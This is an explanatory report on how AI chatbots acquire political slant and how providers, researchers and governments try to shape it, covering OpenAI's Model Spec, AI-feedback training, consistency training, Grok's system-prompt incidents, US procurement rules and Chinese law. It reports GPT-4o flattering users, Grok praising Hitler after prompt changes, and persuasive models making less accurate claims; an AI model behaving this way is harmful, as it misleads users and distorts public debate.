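OpenAI has repeatedly revised its wording. In January 2025, it removed a statement that models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper on the American economy. A spokesperson said the company wanted to "streamline" the paper and that other documents, including the Model Spec, still emphasised objectivity, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). The next month, it added a commitment to "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

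The new version asked the model to avoid a political agenda while providing important context. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called it naive or disingenuous to imply that context could be separated from controversy. The criticism is fair for the minimum wage, where data on child poverty and data on small-business closures are both relevant. A model that mentions only one has helped one side without saying anything false.

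Newsroom America explains that under the October 2026 version, GPT should not treat its prediction of what users would like to hear as a sign that they want a one-sided answer. If a user has spent weeks complaining about her employer, for example, GPT should still give her a balanced answer on the minimum wage unless she asks for something else.

OpenAI also added a section on how earlier conversations and memories should inform GPT's understanding of what people want. The two rules are compatible in principle, since GPT can remember that a user works in a restaurant, and so discuss restaurant wages, without concluding that she wants to hear the union's case. This distinction is harder to maintain in practice. In the Princeton audit, days after the update, memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly towards the user's own party.

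In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised that personalisation in its own products would never override any rule ranked above a "guideline", its weakest kind of default. Mowshowitz found this group of commitments unchanged a year later. Since objectivity ranks above a guideline, the shift that the Princeton researchers measured looks like a small, unintentional breach of OpenAI's own rules.

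OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. *SpecEval* (2025) found that significant gaps remain between providers' detailed specifications and what their models do. One of its examples is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

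Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. Such cases are common in politics. An example showing GPT how to be objective about the employment effects of a large wage increase would be more useful than one about whether the Earth is flat.

OpenAI also warned in the 2025 version that the published text might not include every detail, though it promised that the text was fully consistent with how the company wanted its models to behave. Someone who disagrees with the treatment of wages therefore can't be sure that the public document contains the relevant instruction.

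### From written principles to AI feedback

A specification can influence a model even if no rater reads it, because another model can apply the specification's principles to thousands of answers. Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, the first prominent version of this method, used the following steps.

1. Researchers wrote 16 principles in plain English, each asking for some version of the less harmful answer.
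2. The model answered prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. It then criticised its own answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, several times over. Anthropic trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers.
3. The retrained model wrote two answers to each prompt. A second model, acting as judge, received both answers with one of the principles and had to choose between options A and B.
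4. Anthropic fitted a reward model to these choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, and trained the chatbot to score highly.

The judge in step 3 provides more than a single vote. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Anthropic could read off how strongly it favoured each letter:

$$p = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

For example, answer A might support a higher minimum wage and answer B oppose one, and the principle might be to choose the "fairer" answer. If the judge gives the letter A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.30, then $p$ is 0.6. The reward model is then trained as if 60% of a large panel of raters had preferred A. The amplification formula shows that, with a weak training penalty, this could be enough to make the chatbot support a higher wage nearly every time.

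In one variant, Anthropic let the judge reason in writing before it chose. The judge then gave overconfident probabilities, close to 0 or 1, so the researchers restricted them to between 0.4 and 0.6 to make training more stable. On a political question, this would also limit how strongly any single comparison could favour one side, but it wouldn't change which side the judge favoured.

AI feedback gives the few people who write its principles the influence that raters used to share. Anthropic's AI judge produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, each using one of 16 principles drawn at random, so each principle applied to about 11,400 comparisons, or 6%. In Anthropic's earlier human dataset, the busiest workers averaged about 4% each. Rewriting one principle therefore affects about as much data as replacing one or two busy raters. But one person can rewrite all 16 principles in an afternoon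 and rerun the judge, while replacing every rater would take a provider months of recruitment.

Raters also make different mistakes. If one overvalues confident prose about wages and another undervalues it, their errors partly cancel out. An AI judge has the same biases in every comparison. If it treats "living wage" as slightly fairer wording than "wage floor", it will do so thousands of times, and the reward model will learn the preference as reliably as if Anthropic had intended it. Drawing principles at random reduces the effect of any one sentence, but it doesn't change the judge's own biases.

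Outsiders can read and criticise written principles, which is an advantage over raters' private opinions. Anthropic's researchers admitted that they had chosen the original 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and they thought a wider group should redo the work. The company later experimented with principles drafted by members of the public, but Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of the current constitution.

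Anthropic uses the current constitution to judge harm, and Claude models also use it to generate training conversations, write answers that fit it and rank possible answers. In late 2025, the company published some of the character traits it rewards in training. One has Claude try to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This sentence probably influences Claude's politics more than any individual rater does. The standard is hard to meet, since a correct answer about climate change or the effects of rent control can make a model sound liberal or conservative.

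OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In late 2024, it described a method called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of safety rules and a judge that can see those rules scores its answers. OpenAI developed the method for safety, so it isn't clear how much the company relies on it for political questions.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

The instruction "be even-handed" is difficult to train on because a judge has to know what even-handedness looks like in a particular answer. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, proposed a way to score it. They focus on bias that readers would miss in a single answer.

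For example, they asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity and then, in the same words, to attack Islam. It gave a long list of Christianity's harms, including colonialism and the cover-up of sexual abuse. For Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack, offered a critique of particular laws and movements, and reminded the user that Muslims are diverse. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, and the difference is visible only when someone compares them.

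Phan and colleagues built 50 such pairs, including Obama and Reagan, socialism and capitalism, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each pair, they asked models to argue for and against both subjects. A judge model then checked the answers for 38 slanting techniques, such as choosing unrepresentative examples or holding one side to a stricter standard of proof.

They report two scores. "Sentiment consistency" measures whether the model uses similar rhetoric for both subjects, and "helpfulness consistency" measures whether it does what the user asked. Each score makes it harder to game the other. A model could hedge on everything, which would make its rhetoric consistent but its answers useless. It could also write whatever propaganda each user requested, which would be helpful but slanted.

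The name of the second score is a little misleading, because the judge rates each answer separately and Phan and colleagues average the results. A model that was half-helpful to everyone would be perfectly consistent but score only 50%. The researchers evidently want models to help both sides as well as treat them equally, which is reasonable but adds a value judgement to neutrality.

To train a model, they first had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. These served as anchors. A judge, also Gemini, then placed the model's own answer on a scale from 1, close to the left anchor, to 5, close to the right one. An answer at 3 earned the most. The reward for an answer $y$ was

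$$r(y) = r_{\text{bias}}(y) \times r_{\text{help}}(y)$$

The first term measures how close the answer is to the midpoint, and the second measures how useful it is. Phan and colleagues multiply the two, so an answer must do well on both to get a high score. Suppose a perfectly balanced answer gets 1 for balance and a slanted one 0.5, while a useful answer gets 1 for usefulness and a vague one 0.2. A balanced but vague answer on the minimum wage then scores 0.2, a useful but slanted one 0.5, and a balanced and useful one 1. Adding the terms instead would have given the vague answer 1.2 out of a possible 2, a fairly high reward for hedging.

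They mixed this with a second set of prompts that rewarded only helpfulness, about 500 of each kind. The model was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba. GPT-5.5, which was not used in the training, then judged the results.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
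| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The trained model beat every larger one on both scores, which is less surprising given that only Phan and colleagues trained their model for this kind of test. The results on Anthropic's even-handedness prompts are more persuasive because those prompts differ a good deal from the training prompts. Training raised the model's score on them from 82% to 98%, while GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 91%.

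Grok 4.3 scored only 53% on Anthropic's prompts. In 2025, Anthropic had given an earlier version, Grok 4, a score of 96%. The tests used different graders, which could explain part of the drop but seems unlikely to explain all of it. A model's good score may therefore be weak evidence of how its successor will perform.

Phan and colleagues also tested whether a system prompt could achieve the same thing without training, using the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much. Asking a model to be balanced seems to make it more cautious, at least by this measure, whereas training can improve both balance and helpfulness.

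The main weakness is the anchors. If Gemini wrote a mild left-leaning answer and an extreme right-leaning one, their midpoint would be right of centre. For example, on a scale from −10 to +10, anchors at −2 and +8 would teach the model that +3 is balanced. Phan and colleagues checked several models' anchors before choosing Gemini's, and they acknowledge that any remaining asymmetry would shift what the trained model treats as balanced. They have not yet tried anchors written and labelled by people.

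The midpoint may also be the wrong target when the evidence favours one side. Phan and colleagues believe their method affects only the contested gap between the left and right versions and leaves consensus positions alone. That should hold if both anchors are based on the same facts. But if a small wage increase would eliminate millions of jobs according to the right anchor and none according to the left, the answer halfway between them could be wrong, and the reward includes no check for this.

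Pairing subjects requires judgement too. Someone might think that socialism deserves harsher criticism than capitalism, or the reverse, because of what each has done. Phan and colleagues' method would count harsher criticism of either as bias. Their pairs are also American or at least Western. Each test is a single question and answer, so it would miss a model that became less helpful after a user revealed their politics.

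Even so, this is one of the clearest demonstrations that a provider can change a model's political behaviour deliberately and with little effort. About 1,000 prompts were enough, and no human rater labelled anything as left or right. The definition of balance came from the people who wrote the 38 techniques and the model that generated the anchors.

### Grok and the system prompt

Changing a system prompt is even faster. In early 2025, Mowshowitz warned in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that anyone with access to a model's highest-level rules could direct it towards any objective. He was writing about OpenAI, but examples soon emerged at xAI.

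In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company removed the instruction.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt early that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change violated its policies but did not name the person responsible. Out of Control, a newsletter critical of "woke AI", noted that xAI promised new procedures for reviewing changes. xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

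Those measures addressed unapproved changes, but the next problem followed changes that the company had approved. In June, Musk was annoyed that Grok had relied on Rolling Stone and Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog he was suing. "You are being updated this week", he told the chatbot in a post quoted by Musk Watch. He also asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training, though it isn't known whether xAI used them.

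In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Users soon complained that Grok had tilted to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

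Many people concluded this line had caused the posts. Four days later, xAI instead blamed an update to code that supplied instructions to the version of Grok replying on X, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. For 16 hours, Grok had received older instructions, including one that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another to match the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to copy extremists when it replied to them.

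xAI's account is plausible, but outsiders can't check it fully. Both sets of instructions encouraged Grok to be politically incorrect, so the one that xAI removed first may also have contributed. PolitiFact concluded that Grok's training and the material it gathered from X probably played a role as well. A prompt can only draw out what a model is already able to write, and one trained differently might have responded to the same words with mild sarcasm.

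The May and July changes to Grok's instructions altered its public behaviour within hours. By contrast, xAI's tutors had been looking for "woke ideology" since at least February, and American readers still rated Grok as left-leaning that summer. The comparison is imperfect, because making a chatbot repeat one claim or imitate extremists is easier than moving its answers on 30 policy questions. But xAI needed no new raters or training data to change the instructions, and it could reverse each change as quickly as it had made it.

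Users caught the changes because the results were bizarre, such as an answer about South African farmers to a question about baseball. If xAI, or one of its employees, had told Grok to mention employers' costs first whenever wages came up, each answer would have looked normal, and finding the pattern would probably have required a systematic test.

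## How governments press on models' political answers

Providers also face political demands from governments. The US federal government makes its demands mainly through the contracts under which its agencies buy AI. China imposes its demands by law on any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public.

### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

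Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises accuracy and scientific inquiry, and expresses uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

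If a Labor Department official asks a chatbot whether the minimum wage should rise, the truth-seeking principle applies to what it says about jobs, and the neutrality principle applies to whether it takes a side. The principles can conflict. The order's definition of DEI includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, and concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". If the official then asks why Black workers earn less on average, a model that describes research on hiring discrimination could satisfy the truth-seeking principle but, on a strict reading, violate the neutrality principle.

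The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. It names no company, but the description fits Google's Gemini in early 2024. Google explained at the time that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense. Someone at Google had chosen the general aim, but probably nobody had intended these results.

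Trump's executive order on "woke" AI applies only to chatbots sold to the federal government, and it calls for caution about regulating how other chatbots work. But at the signing, he encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

### What agencies must ask for

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

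Since that date, every new solicitation or order for a language model has had to include contract terms on the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add such terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles.

Agencies must request four items from every vendor:

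1. An acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model.
2. A model, system or data card. These documents often summarise how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
4. A way for users to complain about answers that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox.

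Large providers already publish most of this material, so meeting the minimum disclosure requirement takes them little extra work. A vendor could supply all four items without revealing anything about how its model answers questions about the minimum wage.

An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it, such as when the public will use the chatbot. Vought's optional list includes system prompts, particularly those on questions "subject to individual interpretation", and the kinds of output that safety filters block. It also includes the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of mirrored political prompts, and any changes a reseller made to the model. Vendors may have to disclose what they changed to satisfy foreign regulators, including those enforcing the European Union's documentation requirements. Agencies should not demand the model's weights, where practicable.

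To enforce these requirements, agencies should declare them "material to eligibility and payment", which supports terminating the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, if the contract is terminated after the vendor has had a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor must also pay to remove the model.

The requirements do not apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow them there too. They also exempt free open-source models and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the guidance relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to supply information.

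### Tilt that nobody intended

If raters' preferences gave a model a lean that nobody planned, its developer has not "intentionally" encoded a partisan judgement and seems to comply with that part of the order. "Manipulate" also suggests a deliberate act. An agency could still argue that a model with a strong lean is not a neutral, nonpartisan tool, whatever caused the lean. The order supports either reading, and Vought's memorandum doesn't specify which applies.

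The case is harder when a provider finds such a tilt in its own tests and sells the model unchanged. A government lawyer could call this intentional, and the provider's lawyer could reply that failing to remove a judgement is different from encoding one. If the government's lawyer is right, a company that tests its models carefully runs a greater legal risk than one that never tests them, which discourages testing. The optional request for bias tests partly offsets this, since a vendor with no results might lose the sale.

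The order also makes an exception for judgements that users can readily see, and vendors may comply by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. An instruction to "mention the effect on small businesses whenever wages come up" could therefore be acceptable if the vendor disclosed it but a violation if the vendor hid it. This exception makes the order as much a rule about transparency as about neutrality, though an agency might still reject an openly slanted model as not neutral.

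However, neither of Vought's lists mentions raters or their instructions. The optional list is only a set of examples, so an agency could ask about both anyway. The closest item covers training or development outside the United States. Under it, a vendor might have to report that contractors in the Philippines rated its model's answers, but not how it selected them or what it told them to reward. An agency following the lists would probably never have learned that xAI told its tutors to look for "woke ideology". People would disagree about whether that instruction makes an ideological judgement or removes one, and an agency would need to see it to decide.

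### From principles to contracts

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, goes further than the order. Under its standard clause, a system by default "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." The clause does not require proof of intent, so it covers a tilt that raters introduced by accident. Users can still ask for a particular perspective.

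Contractors must test their systems for systematic bias, using mirrored prompts where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. If the department finds such bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense. If the contractor fails to do so within the repair period, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations or seek to terminate the contract.

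The phrase "any viewpoint" is very broad. A model that tells an official that human activity is warming the climate disadvantages the opposite viewpoint, but the same clause requires accurate answers. The department doesn't say how to resolve this conflict, even though climate change is relevant to officials who work on energy. For now, the clause excludes management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories.

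The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, moved in the opposite direction. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order in one respect. It left out the order's exception for partisan judgements that users can see, so an openly disclosed slant would have been a violation. The draft also let the GSA test models for "unsolicited ideological content" with its own benchmarks, which it would not have to reveal. Keeping the benchmarks secret stops vendors from training their models to pass them, but it also means vendors can't check whether they are fair.

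Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains that a revised draft in June still required models "developed and monitored" according to the principles. More than 75 comments followed. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir asked the GSA to withdraw the rule. A trade association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, objected that contractors who offer someone else's model generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality". These contractors may never have met the model's raters or seen their instructions.

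According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the final version of the GSA's AI contract clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first. The government can still test for unsolicited ideological content, and it can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and that formal rulemaking is still to come.

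| Text | Requirement on political answers | Unintended tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | No intentional partisan judgements that users cannot see | Unclear |
| Energy Department clause | No systematic favouring of a party, ideology or viewpoint by default | Covered |
| GSA's first draft | No intentional partisan judgements, even disclosed ones | Unclear |
| GSA's final clause | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity | Government may test for it and suspend the model |

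The Pentagon followed on 20 October with a memo that includes templates for requesting documents from vendors and writing the principles into contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risks of a purchase.

No agency appears to have announced that it ended a contract or withheld payment because of a model's political answers. This may only mean that enforcement has barely begun, since the Pentagon issued its templates seven months after the March deadline. Agencies may also have settled complaints privately.

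There is little evidence that the order has changed the models. OpenAI and Anthropic published their political bias tests a few months after Trump signed it, but either company might have done so anyway. Nearly a year after the signing, the Washington Post still found that OpenAI's model gave mostly one-sided, left-leaning answers. The Post did not test versions configured for government users, so its result doesn't show whether those had changed.

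### Public service or political pressure

Supporters of the order argue that the government is only specifying what it buys. Officials use chatbots to summarise evidence and draft letters, and a citizen who depends on a public service can't switch to a competitor if the service's chatbot has a hidden slant. Taxpayers of every party pay for the model. Supporters can also point out that most tests find that models lean left, which gives them a reason to worry about that slant in particular.

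Critics object that the state is defining neutrality and using its purchasing power to impose the definition. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but complains in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She fears officials could label content they dislike as ideological and then refuse to work with its maker. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, called the order's requirement technically and contractually unworkable and greeted the shorter GSA clause with "Hallelujah". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks the final wording still leaves some room for political abuse, though less than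 the drafts did.

If a later president replaced "DEI" in the order with "climate denial" and left the rest unchanged, many people who support the current wording would probably see that as political interference, and many current critics might find it reasonable. The ban on partisan judgements applies to both sides, but the order gives officials looking for a violation a detailed description of progressive ideas and no equivalent description of conservative ones. Vought's memorandum is more even-handed because it leaves "such as DEI" out of its statement of the principle, although the order still contains the phrase.

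The order's effect on ordinary users depends on how providers comply. The GSA's first draft called for testing models as configured for government users, so a provider could write a separate system prompt for them and leave the public version unchanged. Retraining the model instead would affect everyone. Companies may also respond to the political climate when no law requires it, which could be why Apple revised its raters' guidelines months before the order.

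### When pressure becomes unlawful

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power over speech, and no court appears to have decided how it applies to Executive Order 14319. Several Supreme Court decisions suggest the limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court held that the government may set conditions on the programme it funds but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech the officials dislike. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to create the ideological balance it prefers.

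An agency can therefore probably insist that a chatbot for its own staff take no side on the minimum wage. It would have a much weaker case for refusing to buy anything from OpenAI until ChatGPT changed its answers to the public. Threatening the company with an unrelated investigation unless it changed those answers would look like coercion.

All this assumes that a chatbot's answers count as somebody's speech. *Moody* concerned social media companies that select other people's posts. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its chatbots' output was protected speech. A provider that wrote detailed rules for its model's political answers may have a better claim that the answers are its speech than one whose model picked up a slant by accident. But those rules would also show an agency that the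 provider intended the slant.

State officials can apply pressure without buying anything. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded documents on how the companies trained their models and suggested that the answers might violate the state's consumer protection law. A ranking of presidents is mostly opinion, and it is difficult to see how a court could call one false, though a state may have some interest in whether a chatbot advertised as neutral really is. No lawsuit seems to have followed, but a demand for documents can itself be costly and may make a company more cautious.

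The closest thing to a federal test is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though it concerned limits on military use of Claude, not Claude's political answers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded a contract allowing all lawful uses, and when the company refused, he declared Claude a supply chain risk. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to cut the company off from military contractors, according to internetcases' *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic*.

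Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked these measures in March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her reasoning that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it were worried about its chain of command. She found that the government appeared to be punishing the company, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The Pentagon had complained in its own records of Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press", according to an extract in *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*.

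On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a separate case, voting 2–1 to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. According to the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech. The two rulings do not directly conflict, because Lin was considering a wider set of measures and had issued only a preliminary decision. Lawfare later covered a hearing at which both sides asked her for a final decision.

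A provider that refused a contract term on "unsolicited ideological content" might therefore lose the contract with little legal recourse. It would have a stronger case if officials punished it for criticising the term in public, especially if they wrote their reasons down. But officials can present the same punishment as a response to either the refusal or the criticism.

### China's rules

Chinese law is much more direct about political content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. They also ban pornography, false information, and content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt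 companies that develop models without offering them to that public.

A Chinese chatbot can presumably discuss the level of the minimum wage quite freely, but it is much riskier for it to discuss whether workers should form unions outside the official federation to demand a higher one, because the answer could challenge the Communist Party's control of organised labour.

The Measures also regulate raters' work. When companies label data during development, they must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, train their labellers, assess label quality and check samples. Chinese regulators who inspect a provider have an explicit right to an explanation of those rules and of the sources and types of training data. Neither of Vought's lists names labelling rules. The public has no equivalent right, so this right makes providers answerable to the state but not to their users.

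TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set out how a company should test a model before applying to register it. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, but no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. This means a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. National standards on generative AI services and on the security of data labelling took effect in November 2025. They are formally voluntary, but a company that needs regulators' approval has good reason to follow them.

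Models from Chinese companies do show effects consistent with these rules. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted sharply towards China during post-training, and DeepSeek's model consistently supported the Chinese government. The law may not be the whole cause. Most of the other models that Bladon and Bent tested also shifted towards their developers' home countries or regions, and the American developers faced no comparable law. Chinese raters and training text could also have contributed. In 2025, American readers saw little slant in DeepSeek's answers on US politics, so any effect of the rules seems concentrated on subjects that matter to Beijing.

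The American order is much weaker than China's system. A US company that ignores it loses federal customers but can still offer the public whatever political answers it likes. A company can also challenge the government in court, as Anthropic did. Critics of the order are less concerned that it already resembles China's system than that officials could use vague terms and secret tests to get similar deference from companies that depend on federal contracts.

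### The next US Congress

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. They could question officials about the order or pass a law against it, but Trump could veto the law, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The memorandum will expire during that Congress's term, but OMB's director decides whether to extend it.

Congress may have more influence by finding out how agencies apply the principles, but another order Trump signed in November 2026 could make this harder. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as protecting executive privileges from "congressional overreach". *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that agencies can suspend or debar companies that fail to comply. A committee that wants to know which questions the government uses to detect "unsolicited ideological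 content" may therefore struggle to find out from the companies that had to pass the test.

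## Who authorised these decisions

A federal agency that dislikes a chatbot's political answers can stop paying for it. A voter who asks the same chatbot about the minimum wage has much less power over its provider. Her neighbour, who never uses chatbots but has to live with whatever she and others vote for, has none. People who see an accountability gap here usually argue along these lines:

1. Providers' decisions about raters and rules affect what people think about politics, and therefore affect public debate.
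2. A small number of people make those decisions.
3. The people affected cannot see the decisions, did not authorise them and cannot reverse them.
4. Anyone with that kind of power over others should have to answer for how they use it.

Political scientists often use Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which someone who acts must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question them, judge the explanation and impose consequences. A minister who raises the minimum wage has to defend the decision before a parliament that can bring down the government. OpenAI published its reasons for rewriting the Model Spec in October 2026, but a reader who found them weak could do little except stop using ChatGPT.

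Accountability differs from a mandate, which is authorisation to decide, given by the people affected or their representatives. A surgeon has no mandate from voters, but a medical board can make her explain her decisions and can take away her licence. An AI provider could also become accountable without being elected.

Few people write the rules for AI models. Two people, for example, wrote most of Claude's constitution. Training text also influences a model. Millions of people wrote that text, and it seems to account for much of the political lean in open models.

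People can see and reverse some of these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their behaviour specifications, and a user can ask either company's chatbot to argue the other side. But providers keep most rating instructions secret, and users see only the finished text, which Lodoen and Orchard describe as seemingly authorless. Someone who suspects a slant in an answer about wages can't tell whether it came from a rater, a company rule or an old newspaper column in the training data.

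The first premise needs the most evidence, because a slanted answer that changes nobody's mind gives its provider little power.

### Whether slanted chatbots change minds

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats discuss politics with a chatbot. The researchers gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them. They chose fairly obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and the Lacey Act, an American law against wildlife trafficking.

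On the conservative topics, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift to the right of Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot shifted left. In another task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

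On the liberal topics, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved both groups to the left. Fisher and colleagues had checked that the neutral chatbot was centrist, and it refused to take a stance on 76% of the Political Compass statements. A chatbot can apparently pass a test of neutrality and still shift opinions in one direction.

The conditions favoured persuasion because the researchers instructed the slanted versions to favour a particular side and participants had few existing opinions. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* notes that the experiment measured only immediate effects.

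A much larger set of experiments followed people for longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which had instructions to persuade them, about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models shifted these ratings by about 9 to 12 points relative to a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

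Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two releases of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training. The newer one shifted people's political opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the older one. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. OpenAI's post-training decisions seem to have made the newer release better at changing political opinions, though presumably the company did not intend this. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

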